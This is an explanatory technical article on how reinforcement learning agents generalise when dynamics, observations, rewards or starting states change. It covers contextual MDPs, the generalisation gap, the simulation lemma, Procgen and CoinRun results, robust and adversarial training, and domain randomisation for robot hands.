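# Generalisation in reinforcement learning when dynamics, observations or rewards change

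## What can change between training and use?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent usually learns in one set of conditions and works in another. For example, engineers may train a robot in a simulator and then run it on hardware, or train it in a laboratory and then sell it for use in many different kitchens. Generalisation means how well the agent's behaviour still works in the new conditions.

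For a long time, most reinforcement learning research did not measure how well agents cope with changes between training and use. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that standard benchmarks such as Atari games test an agent in exactly the environment it trained in, whereas researchers who train image classifiers routinely hold back separate test data. Agents that scored well in their training environment did badly on slightly altered versions of it, and often a new random seed for the starting position was enough to make them fail.

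### A robot arm, a box and a camera

A robot arm might, for example, have to push a box across a table to a marked spot, using a camera to see the table. The *state* at each moment consists of the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the position and speed of the box. The agent picks an *action*, here a command to the motors. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state. They depend on the friction between the box and the table and on the mass of the box. After every step the agent receives a *reward*, a single number such as minus the distance between the box and the target. The *observation* is the camera image, which contains less information than the state because one still picture does not show how fast the box is sliding.

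A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. An *episode* is one run of the policy, from a starting state until the task is over or a set number of steps has passed. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

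A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T (the dynamics) and a distribution p over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *partially observable* MDP adds a set of observations O and a function φ that maps each state to what the agent sees. Because a single observation can leave out relevant information, the policy may take the whole history of the episode as input, for instance through a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.

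### The same problem in many versions

An MDP describes one arm on one table. To describe many tables, Kirk and colleagues use the *contextual MDP*, which Hallak and colleagues proposed in 2015. Its state consists of an ordinary state that changes from step to step and a *context* c that the environment draws at the start of each episode and keeps fixed throughout. The reward, the dynamics, the observation function and the starting state may all depend on c. For any fixed c, the contextual MDP is an ordinary MDP. A generalisation problem is a contextual MDP with one set of contexts for training and another for testing, and the goal is the highest expected return on the test set.

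Each of the three main kinds of change affects a different part of this object. Putting a rubber mat under the box changes T, so a push that used to move the box ten centimetres now moves it four. Hanging new wallpaper behind the table changes φ, but the box still responds to every push as before. Moving the marked spot changes R, so a movement that used to earn a high reward now earns a low one.

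These changes require the agent to know different things. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a fair benchmark should admit a single policy that is optimal in every training and test version. New wallpaper meets this condition if it hides nothing, because the best push stays the same and the policy can ignore the wall. A hidden change in friction violates the condition, because the best push changes but a policy that sees only positions and velocities at one instant cannot tell a slippery table from a rough one. The problem was fully observed and is now partially observed, so the policy needs either the friction value or enough recent history to infer it. The agent must also see the target or be told where it is. Irpan and Song grant that a policy that does well on average over hidden frictions may be good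 enough in practice, even though it is optimal for none of them.

### Starting states and mixed changes

A fourth kind of change is in where an episode begins, such as the position of the box or the layout of a game level. It is the easiest to confuse with the other three because benchmarks so often combine it with them. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 76% varied the starting state or layout, 53% the observations, 36% the reward and 35% the dynamics. About 62% varied several of these, only one varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone. Kirk and colleagues attribute this mostly to practical reasons, since changing how a simulated scene looks takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. In OpenAI's Procgen, a widely used set of arcade-style games, one random seed determines both the layout of a level and its look. When an agent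 trained on 200 levels does worse on new ones, the score alone does not show whether the layout or the look caused the drop.

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark similar to the box-pushing example. A simulated three-fingered robot moves blocks, and the experimenter can set floor friction, block mass, colours, starting position and goal separately. Each variable has one range for training and another for testing; floor friction, for example, runs from 0.3 to 0.6 in training and from 0.6 to 0.8 in testing. Agents trained to push a block from one fixed start to one fixed goal still coped when the block started elsewhere, probably because they had pushed it all over the floor while learning, but they did badly when the goal moved. A second group, trained with varying goals, handled new goals well. A third, trained with every variable changing at once, learned almost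 nothing, even after 100 million steps. The algorithms date from 2020, but the experiment shows that one overall "generalisation score" would have revealed little about any of these agents.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between reachable and unreachable test states. In their grid world of four rooms, a new starting position with a familiar goal and familiar doorways is reachable because the agent could have moved there during training, while a new arrangement of doorways is unreachable. They trained agents on 40 starting states and varied only how long the agents kept exploring. Longer exploration barely changed the return in training but raised it on unseen starting states of both types. A test that varies only the starting position therefore partly measures how thoroughly the agent explored.

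Real equipment also varies in which actions are available, but Kirk and colleagues' four kinds of change hold the set of actions fixed. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) offers 6,000 simulated buildings in which an agent runs the heating and ventilation, with separate tests for changed goals, building physics and controls. In one test, the agent learns with 5 actuators and then has to work with 10. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) also count the way a chosen action is carried out as a separate source of change, alongside starting state, observation, dynamics and reward.

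Outside benchmarks, changes in dynamics, observations and reward mostly occur together. In Kirk and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the destination sets the reward, weather and light affect the observations, and the road surface affects the dynamics. Moving a robot policy from simulator to hardware changes the dynamics and the images, but usually not the reward.

### What the agent may do once it arrives

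Suppose the arm now faces a table it has never touched. Its results depend heavily on what the test rules allow next.

Under the strictest rule, the designers freeze the policy and run it on the new table with no prior data from that table. This is *zero-shot generalisation*. Kirk and colleagues use a definition that scores the policy by its return within a single episode and forbids any training on the test contexts, but allows memory. An arm with memory can push the box, detect that it slid less far than expected, and push harder the second time. Its network weights do not change, so this adaptation within an episode counts as zero-shot, although a policy that reacts only to the current image could not do it.

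Looser rules allow further learning on the new table. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent across many tasks so that it can learn a new one in a handful of episodes. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a robot cook that must find its way around a customer's kitchen. Some applications allow a few episodes whose return does not count, and agents trained under that rule learn to explore more boldly than agents scored from the first step. Other methods train on data from the target system for much longer. A zero-shot score measures performance before any practice on the real table, so comparing it directly with a score after an hour of practice there gives the second method an unfair advantage.

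The similar phrase *zero-shot reinforcement learning* refers more narrowly to acting on a newly specified reward function without further training, while the environment's dynamics stay the same.

### Inside and outside the training range

How far the test contexts are from the training contexts matters as much as the kind of change. In the mildest case, both come from the same distribution, as in Procgen. Even then, a policy can fail by memorising the training contexts. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes this as the typical result when there are few training environments.

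In the harder case, the training and evaluation distributions differ. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints (2026)* frames transfer under mismatched dynamics this way, with separate distributions over masses, frictions and delays for training and evaluation. Kirk and colleagues give an example that distinguishes several kinds of difference. Training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and also varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 lies within what the agent has seen. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way. A test at friction 0.2 lies outside the training range, where they argue there is no reason to expect a standard method to behave correctly.

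### The generalisation gap

A common measure of the damage is the *generalisation gap*, the average return in training contexts minus the average return in test contexts:

gap(π) = return of π in training contexts − return of π in test contexts

The generalisation gap can be misleading on its own. If one policy for the arm averages 90 in training and 60 in testing, and another averages 50 and 48, the second has a much smaller gap, but the first is the better one to use. A policy that moves the arm at random does equally badly on familiar and unfamiliar tables, so its gap is about zero. The gap also changes when the test contexts happen to be easier or harder than the training ones, whatever the policy has learned. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods by test return first and using the gap as a supplement, for example to choose between methods with nearly equal test returns.

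*Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two policies and two contexts. Policy A earns 10 points in the first context and 5 in the second, while policy B earns 0 and 8. Training in the first context yields A, which loses 5 points when it moves to the second. Training in the second yields B, which loses 8 when it moves to the first. The distance between the contexts is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both losses. A's loss of 5 also does not show that B would have earned 8 in the second context.

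### Why every method has to assume something

No single method can cope with every change, as a small addition to the running example shows. Suppose that during training a red patch on the table is always under the target. In one possible test world, the patch is decoration and has moved away from the target. In another, the patch marks the target, wherever it lies. The training data are consistent with both. A policy that ignores the patch succeeds only in the first world, and a policy that follows it succeeds only in the second. Kirk and colleagues conclude more generally, by analogy with the "no free lunch" theorems of optimisation, that better generalisation in some settings could mean worse generalisation in others.

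Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that similarity between environments is enough alone to guarantee generalisation only when the differences are very small. They consider episodes of H steps with a total return of at most 1. If rewards and transition probabilities differ between environments by much less than 1/H at each step, the differences add up to little over an episode, and a policy that is good in one environment is good in all. Once the rewards differ by around 1/H per step, this guarantee no longer holds. The proof constructs environments that have identical dynamics, are each easy to solve separately, and share a policy that is optimal from the starting state. Finding a policy that does well across them can still take a number of simulator queries that grows exponentially, as the smaller of |A|^H and 2^d, where |A|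 is the number of actions and d the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, fifty steps and at least fifty features, that is on the order of 10^15 queries. The same holds when the rewards match and the dynamics differ slightly.

This is a worst case, built to hide the shared policy, and real tables and boxes are presumably easier. Malik and colleagues also found that learning becomes efficient again if one policy is near-optimal from every state in every environment, but they proved this only for environments with the same deterministic dynamics, which they call a toy setting. Under that condition the rewards may differ by any amount, so the kind of structure the environments share matters more than how similar they are numerically.

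Practical methods each rely on their own assumptions about structure. Domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many simulated environments with randomly drawn parameters, assumes that real values, such as friction, lie within the range the designer chose. Methods that learn to ignore irrelevant visual details, such as wallpaper, assume that the images come from a small hidden state that doesn't include those details. Successor features, a technique for handling changed rewards, require every new reward to be a weighted sum of features fixed in advance.

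## Why does a policy that does well in training fail after a change?

Suppose the table is slightly more slippery than in training, and the robot arm's policy still picks the same push in every state. Each push sends the box a little further, and the errors carry over into later steps. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, gives an upper bound on how much return the arm can lose this way.

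### How small errors in the dynamics add up

The lemma compares one fixed policy in two worlds that have the same states and actions, such as a simulator and a real table. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards, written V(s) in the first world and V̂(s) in the second. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is the return from a reward of 1 at every step. For γ = 0.99, this upper limit is 100.

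Two numbers measure how much the two worlds differ. The reward error ε_R is the largest difference in expected reward in any state. The dynamics error ε_T is the largest L1 distance between the two worlds' next-state probabilities, the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. An ε_T of 0.01 means at most half a percentage point of probability has moved from some next states to others.

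Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce a short proof. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The gap between V(s) and V̂(s) therefore has three parts:

- The immediate rewards differ by at most ε_R.
- The worlds weight the next states differently. At worst, a probability of ε_T/2 moves from a state worth 1/(1−γ) to a state worth 0. After discounting, this costs at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)).
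- The next state has a value gap of its own. If G is the largest gap in any state, this part is at most γG.

Adding the parts gives G ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γG. Subtracting γG from both sides and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

With γ = 0.99 and reward and dynamics errors of 0.01 each, the reward error can lower the return by up to 0.01/0.01 = 1 point on a scale of 100, and the dynamics error by up to 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.0001) = 49.5 points. The dynamics error can do more harm because a wrong transition can leave the agent in a bad state for the rest of the episode, while a wrong reward lowers the return a little at each step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the dynamics term grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, the same two errors could lower the return by at most 0.1 and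 0.45 points on a scale of 10.

These figures are worst cases, and the second is too pessimistic even for a worst case. The proof charges for a fresh dynamics error at every step, although probability that has already gone astray cannot go astray again. Lobel and Parr track it properly and derive an exact limit:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

For the same numbers, this gives 33.1 points for the dynamics error alone and 33.8 for both errors together. They also construct a pair of worlds that reaches the limit. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, the agent has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling permanently into a state that gives no reward. For the arm, this would be like the box falling off the table. An ordinary change in friction is probably much less harmful, because a policy can observe the box overshooting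 and correct the next push.

The lemma applies to an existing policy. Malik and colleagues constructed a worst case showing that finding one policy that does well in several environments can be far harder.

The lemma also gives no useful limit on the loss when observations change. It assumes that the policy takes the same action in each state as before, but a network may output anything when it receives an unfamiliar image. New wallpaper, for example, does not change the physical states, rewards or dynamics, so ε_R and ε_T are both zero and the lemma's limit is zero, even if the policy acts differently and loses reward. Treating the images themselves as states does not help. If the new images never occur in training, the two worlds' next-state distributions do not overlap, ε_T takes its maximum value of 2, and even the exact limit permits a loss of 99 points out of 100.

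### Relying on the scoreboard

A policy's response to a new image depends on which parts of the training images it learned to rely on. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied policies that rely on features correlated with reward in training but not elsewhere, and named this problem *observational overfitting*.

One example comes from the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with 47 levels for training and 11 for testing. The agent earns reward for moving to the right. Maps of which pixels most influenced the policy highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. In a deterministic game, the timer is a good guide to the character's progress. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached a training reward of 5,000, the level at which training stopped for agents that saw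 the whole screen.

Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a larger one, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The scoreboard was therefore part of the problem, but the modest gain suggests it was not the main cause.

A linear control problem shows why training does not remove such habits. The agent receives two transformed copies of a state made up of 100 numbers. The transformation for the first copy is the same in every level, while the one for the second is random, differs from level to level and produces 1,000 numbers. Within a single level, either copy contains everything the agent needs, so a policy can act perfectly using either or both. Only a policy that gives the second copy zero weight works in every level. Song and colleagues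 proved for a one-step version that gradient descent from a random start never removes the unwanted weight. In their experiments, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the size of the second copy. Adding linear layers shrank the gap, although they do not let the policy represent anything new.

### How many levels does an agent need?

Training on more levels makes level-specific cues less useful. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many levels this takes. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level from a number. The character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. (With the coin always in the same place, a high score cannot show whether the agent wants the coin or merely runs right, a question that belongs to goal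 misgeneralisation.)

They trained each agent for 256 million steps, either on a fixed number of levels between 100 and 16,000 or on an unlimited supply. The table gives scores out of 100 for a small three-layer network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
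| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but failed about a third of new levels. The deeper network did almost as well on new levels as on training levels after training on 4,000, while the small one needed about 16,000. Generalising to new mazes was harder. An agent trained on 16,000 mazes scored 99 on those mazes and 87 on new ones.

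Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to Procgen's 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where finishing one level led to the next, much as in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the order became random at test time, almost nothing they had learned carried over to other levels.

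These results date from 2018 and 2019, but researchers still use the benchmarks, usually with 200 training levels per game at the easy setting. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents inside a learned model of the game and reports gains on new levels ranging from 17% on CoinRun to 48% on Jumper. The comparison in each game is with the best method that learns from recorded data without such a model. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) reports significant gains on Procgen from a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of its input. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the same 200-level setting to test a method for stabilising deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the return from each action.

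In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared trained agents with a policy that presses buttons at random. Training was short, at 8 million steps for most games. In Heist, where the player collects keys to open locks, agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, had an average return of 2.88 on new levels, while the random policy averaged 3.15, a difference within the noise. Extending training to 25 million steps raised the agents' return on training levels to 6.94, well above the random policy's 3.54 there, but left their return on new levels unchanged.

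### When the agent cannot know which world it is in

Training on a finite set of levels always leaves some uncertainty about new ones. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this uncertainty changes which policy is best, even if the agent can see everything in every level.

Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten labels is correct. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 times. In training, the best policy is to name the correct label at once, which the agent can learn to do because the picture determines the label. Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm, on 10,000 pictures. When it mislabelled a new picture, it repeated the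 same wrong label until it reached the guess limit.

Two other versions of the policy did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked by elimination, trying labels from most to least likely. Both did as well as the original in training, but no better, so the training return gave no reason to prefer them.

Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2.

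- A policy that always answers "shirt" makes 20 mistakes whenever the picture is a coat, so it loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average.
- Elimination makes one mistake in that case and loses 0.2 points on average.
- A policy without memory cannot eliminate anything, so it should randomise. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best such policy picks each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Here that means "shirt" two times in three and "coat" one time in three, for an average loss of about 0.8 points.

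The general version of this game is the *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable MDP in which the hidden part is which world the agent is in. Many possible worlds are consistent with a finite training set, and each has some probability given the data. Each episode draws one of these worlds at random, and the agent must act without knowing which one it got, even if it can observe everything else. If the probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return at test time. The best policy usually needs memory, so that it can use early results to work out which world it is in. The best policy without memory may need to randomise.

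The best policy can even avoid every action that is optimal in any of the possible worlds. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 in world A and −2 in world B, a second gives −2 in A and 1 in B, and a third always gives 0. If both worlds are equally likely, each of the first two buttons gives −0.5 on average, so a policy without memory should always press the third. This problem does not arise if a single policy is optimal in every possible world, which is the condition Irpan and Song set for a fair benchmark.

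Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a video game. Ghosh and colleagues' practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. On new levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training until it was lower than that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

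The argument helps explain some otherwise odd results. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that making the agent's actions more random during training improved scores on new levels more than standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout. Keshari ran the same trained policies in two ways, either sampling each action from the policy's probabilities or always taking the most likely one. On new levels of the game Miner, sampling scored 5.93 and taking the most likely action scored 0.60, which is below the random policy's 1.17. A policy that always takes the most likely action may repeat the same failure forever, although Keshari did not isolate this cause. In FruitBot, taking the most likely action did better, scoring 25.79 against 22.89 for sampling. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose randomness can fail badly, because it does not depend on how uncertain the agent is in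 each situation.

### Why wider exploration can help

An agent can also reduce its uncertainty by visiting more states in its training levels. A well-trained agent mostly revisits the states along its best routes, where an irrelevant cue may predict the right action perfectly. In their earlier four-room experiments, Weltevrede and colleagues found that longer exploration made the policy optimal in a larger share of the states it could reach.

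*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this carries over to places the agent could never have reached. The grid is shaped like a cross, with the goal in the centre, and each of the four training tasks has its own starting arm and background colour. Along the best routes, each colour always goes with a different direction, so a policy can succeed by using colour alone to choose the action. But the agent can also travel from the end of one arm to the next. If it does, it encounters every colour in every arm, and colour no longer predicts the right action.

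Explore-Go begins each episode with a random-length period of pure exploration. The main agent then takes over from wherever the exploration ended and trains only on the experience that follows. In the cross-shaped grid, ordinary PPO became nearly optimal in training but did not reliably generalise to a new background colour. Explore-Go learned more slowly, reached similar training returns and did significantly better on the new colour.

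On Procgen, test returns looked better in 3 of the 16 games, slightly worse in 2 and no different in 11. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent did not find enough new situations. The three games where returns seemed to improve all have objects that move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the player hardly moves. Exploration also cannot remove a correlation that holds in every state the agent can reach. For example, if a red patch lies under the target throughout training and the arm cannot move it, exploration will not show that the patch is irrelevant.

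### The same room in a different place

A policy can fail because of the form of its input, even when the rules and the layout stay the same. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested this with world models, which are networks that learn to predict the results of actions. They trained two kinds of agent with world models, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room of a grid and then froze them. The tests included copies of the room 26 or 39 cells further along, with identical walls, obstacles and effects of actions.

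One version of each model received the agent's coordinates on the whole grid and the direction it faced. Its prediction errors rose as the room moved further away, because the coordinates fell outside the range it had trained on. Another version received the direction and the distances to the nearest obstacle in front, behind and on either side, and its predictions stayed much more stable. In the simulation lemma's terms, the true dynamics had not changed, so the error came entirely from the learned model.

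The comparison favours the distances, which do not change when a room moves. Mesbah and Wu also measured errors in predicting a single step, not return, so the experiment does not show how much reward an agent would lose. TD-MPC builds its own internal description of what it observes, but this did not reliably solve the problem. Mesbah and Wu trained a simple readout to recover the agent's position within the first room from that description, and it did not always work in the other rooms.

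## How can training in many simulated worlds prepare a policy for unknown dynamics?

An engineer who trains the robot arm in a simulator must choose a value for the table's friction, and the real table will almost certainly have a different one. A common remedy is to train one policy on many versions of the simulator, each with its own friction, masses and delays. What the policy learns depends on how training combines the returns from these versions into a single score.

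### The average case and the worst case

Domain randomisation takes the average. It draws each context c from a distribution ρ and searches for the policy π with the highest average return, where J(π, c) is the expected return of π in context c:

maximise over π: E_{c∼ρ}[J(π, c)]

*Robust reinforcement learning* instead scores a policy by its worst result over a set U of contexts that the designer considers possible:

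maximise over π: min_{c∈U} J(π, c)

The worst-case version needs no probabilities, only a set, but a single extreme member of that set can determine the whole policy.

In an ordinary MDP, the *Bellman equation* gives the value of each state under the best policy: the reward for the best action plus γ times the average value of the next state. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum over 𝒫(s, a), the set of next-state probabilities that the designer allows for state s and action a:

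V(s) = max_a min_{P∈𝒫(s,a)} [R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′)V(s′)]

With few states, a computer can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

This equation assumes *rectangularity*, which means that the worst-case P can vary independently for every state and action. Real parameters rarely vary that way. Suppose the arm pushes the box across two patches of a table that is either slippery all over or rough all over. On a slippery table it earns 10 on the first patch and 2 on the second, and on a rough table it earns 2 and then 10. The return is 12 either way (ignoring discounting). A rectangular set also contains a table that is rough on the first patch and slippery on the second, where the return is only 4, so the equation prepares the policy for a table that cannot exist. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*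 (2023) proposes a way to relax the assumption when the criterion compares the policy in each world with the best policy for that world.

### One unknown number

A system with a single state variable x shows what robustness costs. The target is x = 0, and without control the error grows by 20% per step, rather like the tilt of a pole that is starting to fall. An action u changes the next state by bu, where the engineer does not know b, the strength of the motor:

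x′ = 1.2x + bu

The policy pushes back in proportion to the error, u = −kx, so each step multiplies the error by 1.2 − bk. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so bk must be between 0.2 and 2.2. The table compares three gains for motor strengths b from 0.5 to 2.5. The last column gives the mean of the squared factor over that range, with every value of b equally likely.

| Gain k | Factor at b = 0.5 | Factor at b = 1 | Factor at b = 2.5 | Stable for b between | Average squared factor |
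|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.8 | 0.17 and 1.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.25 and 2.75 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.5 | −0.55 | 0.29 and 3.14 | 0.19 |

The gain k = 1.2 removes the whole error in one step at b = 1. At b = 2.5 it overshoots by more each time, and an error of 1 centimetre grows to about 3.6 metres in ten steps. The gain k = 0.8 gives the best worst case over this range, because the factor has the same size at both ends and any other gain makes one end worse. However, at b = 1 it leaves 40% of the error after each step. Minimising the average squared factor gives a gain of about 0.7, which does slightly better on average and slightly worse at b = 0.5.

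The largest b that any fixed gain can handle is 11 times the smallest, so no fixed gain would work if the motor strength could vary by more than that. A policy with memory does not have this limit, because after one push it can calculate b from x, u and x′ and switch to k = 1.2/b. If there is no noise, this removes the remaining error on the second push.

### Training against an adversary

The robust Bellman equation needs a table of states, so it does not apply directly to a robot with continuous joint angles. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced a practical substitute, RARL, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Its objective is the *conditional value at risk*, the average return over the worst fraction α of cases, which lies between the overall average and the worst case. If a policy earns 10, 8, 6 and 0 in four equally likely worlds, its average is 6, its worst case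 is 0, and its conditional value at risk for the worst half is 3.

Instead of listing every parameter that might be wrong, RARL represents modelling errors as extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, acts like a force against the direction of motion. A second policy, the adversary, applies forces to chosen points on the simulated robot, such as its feet, and receives the negative of the main policy's reward. Training alternates between two steps:

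1. Freeze the adversary and improve the main policy against it.
2. Freeze the main policy and improve the adversary.

The adversary's maximum force takes the place of α, and a stronger adversary shifts training towards worse cases. In one test, the adversary learned to push a balancing pole further in the direction it was already tilting.

Pinto and colleagues trained simulated walking and hopping robots at one mass and one friction, then tested them at others. For most combinations, RARL policies had clearly higher returns than policies trained without an adversary. Under unchanged conditions, the best two-legged RARL walker also did better (5,854 against 5,418), and the best RARL hopper did about the same (3,590 against 3,614). All the tests were in simulation. The comparison policies trained in a single world, so the experiment does not show whether an adversary works better than domain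 randomisation.

Choosing the adversary's strength is difficult. Pinto and colleagues warn that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable and, in the extreme, can always prevent success. Training can also fail to converge even in simple linear problems, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes in its review of later work. An adversary may also choose variations far harsher than anything in the real world, a problem that *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) tries to address. An adversary that acts at random avoids these problems, but *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) points out that the task then becomes ordinary reward maximisation and yields a less robust policy.

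### From a puck to a Rubik's cube

Randomised simulation is older than deep learning. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), researchers were adding random noise to simulated sensors and actuators in 1995. The modern name, domain randomisation, comes from Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), who randomised the simulator's images rather than its physics in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*.

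Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied the method to dynamics in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. In their task, which closely resembles the running example, an arm with seven joints pushes a puck to a target on a table. For each training episode, the simulator drew a target and new values for 95 physical parameters. Puck friction ranged from 0.1 to 5 and puck mass from 0.1 to 0.4 kilograms (the real puck weighed about 0.2). Sensor noise and the time between actions also changed at every step. The policy was a recurrent network that never received the parameter values. A second network, which estimated returns during training, could use them because they are available in simulation and the real robot does not need this network.

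On the real arm, the recurrent policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A policy without memory, trained in the same randomised worlds, succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a policy trained without randomisation failed all 10. Peng and colleagues then held one parameter fixed at a time. Success fell to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. The trial counts are small, but varying the time between actions and adding sensor noise apparently mattered at least as much as varying friction. The full policy also succeeded 91% of the time with a bag of crisps taped under the puck.

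OpenAI tried a harder task in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). A five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row, without dropping it. The policy trained with all randomisations achieved a median of 13 successes per trial over ten trials on the real hand, compared with 0 for the policy trained without any. Randomising everything except the physical parameters gave a median of 2, as did leaving out only the effects that the simulator did not model by itself. Learning to turn the block took about 100 years of simulated experience in the randomised worlds, compared with about 3 years in a single world.

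The OpenAI team had chosen these ranges by hand. When they later ran the same policy on an updated version of the hand, the average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, therefore developed *automatic domain randomisation* (ADR), which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Start with every physical parameter at its calibrated value, so that each range has zero width.
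2. Collect most training data with all parameters drawn from their current ranges.
3. In some episodes, pick one parameter at random and set it to the top or bottom of its range, while drawing the others as usual. Record how many successes the policy achieves.
4. After enough such episodes for that end of the range, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

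The table shows results for the block. The policies with manual ranges and with two weeks of ADR used the same network, training time and computing power.

| Policy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, updated hand | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Manual ranges, two weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
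| ADR, two weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

A policy trained with manually chosen randomisation ranges scored slightly higher in simulation than one trained for two weeks with automatic domain randomisation (ADR), but far lower on the robot. The simulated test used the manual ranges, so it measured success within them and gave little information about how a policy would perform on a hand whose properties fell outside them.

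Widening the ranges gradually also made learning faster. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges that ADR had reached earlier, the policies learned more slowly on wider ranges.

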